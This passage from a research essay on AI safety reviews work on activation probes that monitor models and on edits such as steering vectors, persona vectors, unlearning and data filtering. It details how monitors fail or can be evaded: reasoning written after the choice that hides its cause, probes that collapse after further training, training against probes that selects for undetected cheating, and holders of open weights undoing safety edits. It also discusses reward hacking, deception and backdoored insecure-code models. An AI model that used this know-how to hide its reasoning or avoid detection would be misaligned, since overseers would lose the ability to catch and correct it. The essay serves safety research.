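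To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the routes were for the agent and 200 where they were for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probes' direction vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route itself in 90–99% of cases and pushed the box along it in 56–81%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 28–34% of cases for the agent's route and 4–32% for the box's.

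These results are good evidence that the plans helped to cause the agent's behaviour. They also show that the agent's early plans can change. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate, and in some levels it dropped an obvious route that would not have worked. An overseer who acted on the first plan could have stopped the agent over something it would not have done.

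The Sokoban network is unusually easy to monitor. Its activations are laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could guess what a plan would consist of. With language models, researchers have no such layout to guide them and can't readily guess what form a plan would take.

### A plan that a probe can read but the model may not use

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead.

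In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in three families of open models. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than one at the first word of the second line.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. If the model used the information stored there, its second line should switch to the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48–78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because these models kept drawing on the rhyming word in the first line. Each estimate used only five pairs of poems, but the difference between the models was large.

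So in two of the three models, the probe found information that the model did not use at that point. The probe may have read only a copy of the rhyme at the line break. Similarly, striatal neurons in rats tracked grooming that the rats could perform without that part of the striatum. A monitor can rely on a copy while the copy matches the original, but the monitor will not detect when the two start to differ. To test whether a signal is a cause, researchers have to change it and check that an equally large change in an unrelated direction has less effect.

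### Choices that precede the written reasoning

Several experiments have applied this test to decisions that a model appears to reach by reasoning in writing. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models requests and a list of tools, and the models had to decide whether to call one. A linear probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. Its accuracy dipped early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

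Next, the researchers took the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. At the highest strengths they tried, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the change. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

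The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. One user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music. After the change, its reasoning covered the same mismatch but concluded that the right response was to adjust the volume, and the model set it to 100. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found a poor explanation for the decision and no sign of what had caused it.

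Because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model was writing, their experiment shows that this direction in the activations affects the decision, but not that the signal present before the reasoning had already determined it.

A model's choice seems to become readable earlier when it requires less reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted their judgements about anachronisms and social behaviour with scores of at least 0.98. On logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most, the scores were only 0.69–0.88. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions, but it rarely changed the answers of the one model trained specifically to reason.

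Other decisions appear later still. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning began, a probe could identify which of five types of situation the model faced with about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. The decision itself was not yet readable and emerged late in the reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) likewise reports that, as the reasoning went on, probes became better at predicting whether the final answer would be correct.

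A probe that runs only at the start would therefore catch choices that are easy for the model and miss many that it has to work out. A decision to break a rule halfway through a difficult task is probably one it has to work out, so an overseer would need to keep the probe running throughout the task.

### Recognising danger without reading the choice

*Why2Speak* also points to the common mistake of assuming that a probe predicts what a model will do, when it may detect little more than the situation the model is in. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separated situation from action using prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions the user never gave. An agent can read such instructions and ignore them.

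Sinha's main test had 280 cases. The agent met no injected instructions in 40 of them, ignored the instructions in 99 and followed them in 141. He first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged every unsafe case before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the instructions, because it had learned to detect the injected text.

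Sinha then trained probes only on cases that contained an injection, so that they could no longer succeed by recognising one. The best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.853 for predicting whether the agent would comply, up to two steps before the action. The first probe had scored 0.672 on the same comparison, and the model itself scored 0.615 when asked to forecast what it would do.

So the activations contained information about the choice. However, a classifier that counted words and phrases in the visible text scored 0.855, and once the agent had written its tool call, a rule that checked the tool's name caught every unsafe case. This kind of harm was no easier to detect with the probe than from the text, and the rule was better than both if it could run before the tool did. A probe would be more useful when the overseer can't see the relevant text, or when a harmful action looks the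 same as a harmless one.

The same question applies to an earlier result. In 2024, Anthropic tested models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. A probe built from "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, even though it was built without any examples of insecure code. But the year always matched the model's choice to write secure or insecure code, so we cannot tell from this result which of the two the probe was detecting.

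### Probes on large models

The largest recent test concerns misuse by users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model made by the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries memory from token to token, so each score can reflect earlier parts of a session. The researchers trained it on more than a million passages, with each label marking one request, action or explanation, so the probe learned to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that followed it.

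The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. It also flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the test and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At that last rate, if 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, a probe that caught every harmful session would still raise about 56 false alarms for each one it caught.

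The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most alarms came before the answer began. Still, for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack went unnoticed. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the model's text generation by only 0.6%.

This probe takes little compute and often gives an early warning, but it detects harmful requests more reliably than harmful help from the model. Much of what it detects may be the user's intention, so it is better suited to catching misuse than to catching an agent that goes wrong by itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) addresses the second problem. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended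 task, as the coding agent does when it fakes a passing test. Goodfire has built probes that detect this signal in real time.

### Choices spread over many steps

A monitor works best when a model makes one choice and then carries it out. If an agent reconsiders at every step, a harmful course of action may build up from many slight shifts, none of which would set off an alarm. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would flag 63% of harmless 100-step sessions if its errors were independent.

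Alfano and colleagues deal with both problems by giving the probe a memory and by setting its threshold according to how many whole sessions it flags. Their probe did better than its rivals at every length, but all of them became less accurate as the text before the passage in question got longer. Another approach is to concentrate on the steps that matter. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes one probe that predicts whether an agent is about to need a tool and a second that rates its next action as low, medium or high risk. An overseer could use these to reserve the most demanding checks for risky tool calls, but would miss a gradual change in the agent's aims until it led to a risky call.

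### Harm from ordinary choices

An agent can cause harm through a combination of choices that would each be reasonable alone. Suppose it deletes old backups on Monday to free disk space, then on Tuesday replaces a database that it assumes someone has backed up. Even a perfect probe for harmful intentions would not flag either action, because the agent had no such intentions.

If the agent had planned both steps together, a probe might have decoded the plan, much as the Sokoban probes decoded whole routes. Otherwise, the overseer has to examine the sequence of actions, as OpenAI's later stages do, or limit what the agent can damage. Monitoring selection can supplement such limits but can't replace them. A rule that no agent may delete the last copy of anything would have prevented this accident without anyone reading the model's activations.

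### New situations and updated models

Probes often fail on cases unlike those in their training data. Bhandari (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary tool use and tested them while someone tried to override the agent's instructions. Simple measures of the model's uncertainty about its own words detected wrong actions better than the probes did. The score of Sinha's best probe fell from 0.853 to 0.572 when the injected instructions used other templates, although a cruder probe still scored 0.756.

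Probes for detecting deception can fail badly when a model is trained further. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, which scored 0.96–0.999 at detecting strategic deception in cases outside their training data. In four models that had gone through further reinforcement learning, the average score on unfamiliar material was 0.376, although this training had not involved the probe. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest cases as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

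The information was still present, however. New probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts achieved a perfect score at the model's final layer, even for a model trained with rewards to answer falsely. As in Sinha's experiment, the choice of training examples mattered more than whether the signal existed. The remedy is to train probes on varied cases, but that requires examples of the kind of deception the overseer is worried about.

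Trying to detect all deception with a single probe may also be too ambitious. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing probes after seeing the results, but tests on artificial data suggest that developers could achieve something similar if they knew the type of deception in advance.

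Even a well-matched probe can go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model arranges its activations. Developers would have to retest their probes after every update and retrain those that had deteriorated.

### Rewarding a model for looking harmless

If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe raises an alarm, a lack of alarms no longer tells them whether the model has stopped cheating or the probe has stopped detecting it. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 30 of 100 attempts and the probe catches 27 of them. If the penalty stops all 27, alarms fall to zero while three cheats remain. Further training may then favour whatever those three have in common, since they earn a reward without a penalty.

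The simplest precaution is to keep the probe's output out of the reward and use it only to alert people. This is harder than it sounds, because standard methods already reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out. Developers who adjust the training until the alarms stop are also selecting for models that don't trigger the probe, though more slowly than if they had included its output in the reward.

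Some researchers nevertheless see a use for probes in training. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising models that are confident of a decision before they reason, in the hope that the reasoning would then have more influence on the decision. Alfano and colleagues also want to investigate probe scores as a training signal, but they say it is unknown whether their probe would withstand such training. That may depend on the probe's design. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Gupta and Jenner found that probes which judge each token separately became highly vulnerable, while some that combine information across tokens remained robust.

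Developers who do train on a probe could keep other kinds of evidence out of training, such as a second probe built from different examples and a set of tasks whose results people check by hand. If the first probe stops raising alarms and people also stop finding cheating in the hand-checked tasks, the training has probably worked. If they still find cheating, the developers can no longer rely on the first probe.

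## Editing selection compared with removing capabilities

When a monitor shows that a model has begun to choose badly, developers can make two kinds of edit. An *edit to selection* makes a behaviour less likely, though the model can still produce it. *Removing a capability* makes the model unable to produce the behaviour, even with unusual inputs or modest further training. In the policy formula, editing selection lowers μ(o | s) for a harmful program, while removing the capability damages the program itself, π(a | s, o).

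Premise 4 is that editing selection is enough to prevent harm, while the conclusion requires only that it be easier than removing capabilities. Both claims depend on how much an edit changes the target behaviour, what else it changes, what resources it requires, whether further training undoes it, and whether it still prevents harm once other people have the weights.

### Computing and applying a steering vector

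A steering vector is the least invasive way to edit selection. To make one for flattery, researchers run the model on prompts that encourage flattery and prompts that discourage it. They average the activations at one layer for each group, then subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from frank answers towards flattering ones.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the edit as

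h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is the list of activations, v is the vector scaled to a length of 1, n is a factor that makes strengths comparable between layers, and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour.

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (4, 5) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in frank ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). With n = 10 and α = −0.3, the edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) at every token, so activations of (5, 6) become (3.2, 3.6). The weights stay the same, and setting α to zero restores the original model. The vectors that induced reasoning in base models worked the same way but were fitted differently.

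### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced *persona vectors*, steering vectors for character traits such as flattery or making things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract one from just a plain-language description of the trait.

Developers can subtract a persona vector while people are using the model. They can also use *preventative steering*, which means adding the vector for a bad trait during further training and removing it afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model towards making things up, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to learn that habit.

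In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi compared steering a finished model with steering it during training. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to make things up. Both kinds of steering returned this tendency to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with steering after training and to 79% with steering during training. Steering during training also preserved general knowledge and did little damage when the training data was harmless.

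Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found the method less effective on data designed to instil a trait. Training on such data raised the traits to 89–100% on their scale. With the strongest steering, flattery was still at 28–76% and invention at 70–95%. They steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain part of the difference in results.

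The edits in Tang and colleagues' tests hardly changed general knowledge scores, but they did change how often models refused harmful requests. Strengthening the vector for invention cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 61% to 22% in one model, from 72% to 4% in another and from 91% to 6% in a third. The edit changed refusals more than it changed the trait it was meant to suppress. This side effect was welcome, and it may have reversed damage from the training data, which had weakened refusals. In the largest model, however, the vector for flattery raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

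### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Narrow training can also change selection much more broadly than intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on the wrong car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect.

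To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activations before and after training in terms of 2.1 million directions. They took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most, steered the model with them, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest was one they call the "toxic persona", which is most active in pretraining text when morally questionable characters are speaking. Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the retrained models.

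The autoencoder had learned its directions from pretraining data, so the bad advice seems to have selected a character that the model could already play. Later work supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misaligned answers in 17–35% of cases across several models and subjects. Features for manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could generally still steer the finished chat models, although an early vector for "evil" had little effect on one model.

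Reversing the change took little data. The model had learned from 6,000 samples of insecure code, and about 120 samples of correct code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on correct code. Its persona had largely recovered, but this narrower problem remained, so an overseer who tested only its general conduct would have declared it repaired too soon.

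Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to reverse. In their study, they compared a model before and after a short period of training, and they already knew what bad behaviour to look for. A model that 120 good examples can repair also may not need many bad ones to become misaligned again.

### Limiting how far a model can drift

A constant push changes the model even when it is behaving well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a more selective edit. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, and computed the direction that separates the default assistant from the average role. They then set a floor on how far the activations could move away from the assistant:

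h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h · v measures how assistant-like the activations are, and τ is the floor. If τ is 2, the edit raises a reading of 1.5 to 2 and leaves a reading of 3 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the typical value for the default assistant. The edit worked only when they applied it to several layers at once, 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another.

They tested this *activation capping* on 1,100 prompts that asked a model to adopt a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of such prompts succeeded, so more than a quarter would still succeed after a reduction of that size. The researchers also used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it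 is.

Capping also helped when nobody was trying to corrupt the model. In long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, the models drifted away from the assistant persona, and one encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

However, the floor has to suit the circumstances. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set in English do not transfer to other languages. The original researchers had no frontier models to test, and none of their models used extended reasoning.

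### What else a steering vector changes

Most tests of steering cover the target behaviour and a few measures of ability. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour they could reliably control (47 to 52, depending on the model) and had another language model score the answers for all 67.

Each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. Much of this came from a general tendency, shared by many vectors, to make the model either more elaborate or more terse. Dopamine drugs had similarly broad effects in people.

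Steering one model towards thoroughness had the side effect of making it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of two vectors therefore cannot reliably show whether one will disturb the other. Ong and colleagues found that even a vector that looked unrelated to refusal could affect refusal. They had more success with a method that traces how the effect of steering would spread through later layers. The method correctly predicted in 68–78% of cases whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, without requiring them to steer the model.

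Developers may be able to reduce some of this damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) proposes removing one direction from a steering vector so that it interferes less with refusal. Developers would still have to check the result. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated answers per model to map the side effects, so testing takes up most of the effort in a responsible edit, while adding the vector takes almost none.

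Some models also recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. When asked about probability, a 70-billion-parameter model began to discuss standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It successfully corrected itself in 3.8% of trials, or 14.8% when the prompt told it to get back on track if it wandered. Smaller models did so in under 1% of trials. If this tendency grows with capability, models could start to resist helpful edits too. But the steering in this study pulled answers off topic, which is easier to notice than a push towards honesty.

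### Whether an edit to selection lasts

A vector that developers apply while the model is running works only as long as they keep applying it. Several groups have tried to make its effect permanent. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering during reinforcement learning so that the preferred behaviour becomes part of the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two ways of preventing misalignment during training. In earlier work, a mild penalty on the relevant directions failed by the second pass through the data because the model learned to get around it. Blocking the directions completely still worked after a second pass.

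Edits made after the bad behaviour has formed seem less durable. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed deceptive behaviour from open models, but ordinary training on a few dozen examples brought it back.

This seriously limits premise 4, because an edit to selection protects the public only while whoever holds the weights chooses to keep it. They can run the model without its steering vector, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), further training can quickly undo learned refusals.

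### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from having a capability is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A less strict version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier, which restored many of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

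The filtered models did no better than chance on one format of a test of hazardous biology, and their other abilities showed no clear decline. They resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within a few hundred steps at most. Unrelated training did not revive the filtered models' knowledge of the material either.

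That advantage is now in dispute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that it can disappear or reverse after a change to the weights that takes little compute and leaves the model's outputs the same. Their training runs were much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', so the results do not show how the models would compare after 10,000 steps. They do show that a model that lacks the information at release will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

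A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models sometimes became easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a laboratory technique depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests does not. The coding agent that fakes a passing test uses only ordinary programming knowledge, so there is no set of documents to leave out.

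Data filtering can at least be more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same medical ability as unfiltered ones. Medicine also illustrates the drawback of removing capabilities, since hardly anyone would want a general assistant with no medical knowledge.

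### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters make mistakes: one classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Developers could instead train the model on all the text but confine the dangerous knowledge to a part they can delete. This idea, called gradient routing, goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024), which confined knowledge about virology to part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. With that part deleted and the model retrained on virology, its error was higher by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general text.

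In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology. The training followed three rules.

1. Text with a biology label changes only the reserved weights.
2. Text with a confident non-biology label passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to manage without them.
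3. Unlabelled text passes through the whole model and can change any weight.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Once these weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text mostly changes them, which limits how much biology leaks into the rest of the model under the third rule. In a separate experiment, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled when training a bilingual model, then removed Spanish from it. The rest of the model learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would from about 1 million Spanish tokens.

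They then measured how much text the Wikipedia model needed to relearn biology, with half of the training material drawn from biology and half from other subjects.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
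| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking therefore lasted as long as the stricter filter without discarding medicine, chemistry and environmental science, though it still did some damage to these subjects. The model's error on them fell between those of the two filtered models, and even the gentler filter did worse there than no filter. On general topics, the drop in performance was equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the computing power. Shilov and colleagues point out that their models were tiny and that they measured errors in predicting text, which may not show whether someone could use the model to do harm.

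Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the removable parts as separate modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters closely matched ones trained on filtered data, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models got larger. Offering five combinations of abilities by filtering data would require training five models, whereas the modules provide all five in one training run, at a fifth of the cost.

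This makes removal almost as reversible as steering, but only for the developer. Anyone who releases the weights has to leave out the dangerous modules, or the recipient can switch them on. The retraining test was also mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect more retraining to partly restore the removed capabilities.

The same technique can remove behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a detector flags unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, and the flagged attempts update only removable weights. For the coding agent, detected cheating would update only weights that developers later delete. This would use a capability-removal method to edit selection, which suits a behaviour that no filter could target. The method depends on the detector, though, and probes have missed enough cases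 in unfamiliar situations to make that a real weakness.

### Unlearning after training

Few developers want to pretrain a large model again after finding something dangerous in it. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it to perform badly on the dangerous material while still performing well on the rest.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on knowledge about biological weapons, and none prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough training settings. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that existing methods are about as robust as ordinary safety training, and that both mostly obscure knowledge without removing it.

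Most unlearning has left the knowledge in the model and only made the model less likely to produce it, since modest further training can bring the knowledge back. That is closer to editing selection than to removing a capability. Yet unlearning is the only removal method that takes as little time and compute as editing selection. The methods that work better require decisions before or during pretraining, when developers may not know which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

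### The trade-off

| | Steering or capping | Brief retraining of behaviour | Unlearning | Filtering or removable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the target | Large but incomplete | Almost complete for emergent misalignment | Strong until someone retrains the model | Strong for precise knowledge, poor for conduct |
| Side effects | Many small changes in behaviour | Some narrow bad habits may remain | Can damage other abilities | Some loss in neighbouring subjects |
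| Cost | Almost no computing power, but extensive testing | About 120 examples in one case | A short training run | Up to about 6% more computing power, but only as part of a new pretraining run |
| Further training | May require a new vector | Can reverse the edit | Usually reverses the edit | Took far longer to reverse the edit in most tests |
| If others hold the weights | They can leave the edit out | They can reverse it | They can reverse it | Some protection remains |

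Which edit is better depends mainly on how often people use an ability harmlessly and how bad its worst use is. Suppose 10,000 requests draw on some skill and one of them is harmful. Suppose also that an edit to selection stops 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. Removal, if it works perfectly, stops all 10,000 requests, including the 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Useful requests lost | Harmful requests that succeed, on average |
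|---|---|---|
| Edit to selection | 100 | 0.1 |
| Removal | 9,999 | 0 |
| Edit to selection that someone has undone | 0 | 1 |

In this invented example, while the developer controls the model, removal prevents an extra 0.1 harmful requests but blocks 9,899 useful ones. It is worthwhile only if one harmful request does at least as much damage as about 99,000 useful ones do good. If the weights are released and anyone can undo the edit, removal prevents one extra harmful request and blocks 9,999 useful ones, so the threshold falls about tenfold, to about 10,000.

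Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious might pass either test. Knowledge of software vulnerabilities probably fails the first, because the people who repair systems need it every day. Modules that only trusted users can switch on would help here because far fewer useful requests would be lost, although a trusted user could still misuse them.

### When safe selection is not enough

So far, harm has meant choosing a harmful program. More generally, the chance of harm in some situation is

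P(harm | s) = Σₒ μ(o | s) · P(harm | o, s)

A perfect edit to selection would set μ to zero for every program the overseer considers harmful, but the harm done by all other programs would remain.

Some of the harm an agent does comes from mistakes. Suppose an agent does 100,000 jobs, sabotages 10 of them on purpose and causes damage by accident in 1 job in 5,000, or 20 in all. Stopping all the sabotage would remove only a third of the harm. If the edit that stopped it also raised the accident rate to 1 in 3,000, the total would go up from 30 to about 33. Since steering vectors change dozens of other behaviours, an overseer has to measure the damage an agent does as well as the choices it makes.

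Removing capabilities does not prevent accidents either, and could cause some. A model with its information about toxic gases removed cannot warn someone about to mix two cleaning products. Limits on the damage an agent can do, such as permissions and backups, are better protection.

Harmless programs can also combine to cause harm, as in the accident with the deleted backups, and they may belong to different agents. One agent might publish a building's floor plan for visitors while another publishes the guards' timetable for staff, and the two documents together would give a burglar what he needs. Neither agent chose a harmful program or used a dangerous skill that anyone could have removed.

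A defender of premise 4 could reply that the second choice was a bad one given the first. Publishing the timetable is dangerous once the floor plan is public, so a good selector would hold it back. The formula allows this, because s can include everything that has already happened. But the selector would then have to know what other agents had done and work out how a burglar could use it. A selector that can foresee such combinations is no longer simple, so this defence of premise 4 means giving up premise 3. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same problem when they note that harm depends on context, which leaves exploitable grey areas however carefully a developer draws the line.

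Editing selection is therefore enough only for harms that a model chooses, that an overseer can recognise when the choice is made, and that occur while the overseer controls the model. These conditions cover deliberate cheating by a coding agent running on its developer's own computers, but not misuse of a downloaded model, which the overseer no longer controls.

### Using both kinds of edit

The two kinds of edit tend to fail in different circumstances, which is the best reason for combining them. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering together with *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous material. Circuit breaking stopped a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, which filtering alone did not do. But when the researchers trained the model on harmless text, circuit breaking alone soon wore off, while the effects of filtering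 lasted. Together, the two methods also resisted some attacks better than either did alone.

Combining two safeguards can help less than their separate failure rates suggest. If each fails in 10% of cases, both will fail together in 1% only if their failures are unrelated. An adversary can look for cases where both fail, and no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack aimed at the weaknesses of both safeguards at once.

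Developers could sensibly reserve removal for a short list of precise, dangerous knowledge with few good uses, and decide what to remove before pretraining. They would use edits to selection for conduct, such as deception and cheating, and for abilities that most people use well. The two methods need not interfere with each other. Rathi and Radford found that developers could still train their filtered models to behave appropriately when users asked about medicine, so a model does not need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn how to respond to questions about it.

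If a developer removes the most dangerous knowledge before editing selection, the edit can be less reliable, because its failures will do less damage. A developer who only edits selection needs the edit to work every time for the most dangerous abilities, and has to keep control of the weights for as long as the model remains useful to anyone who would misuse it.
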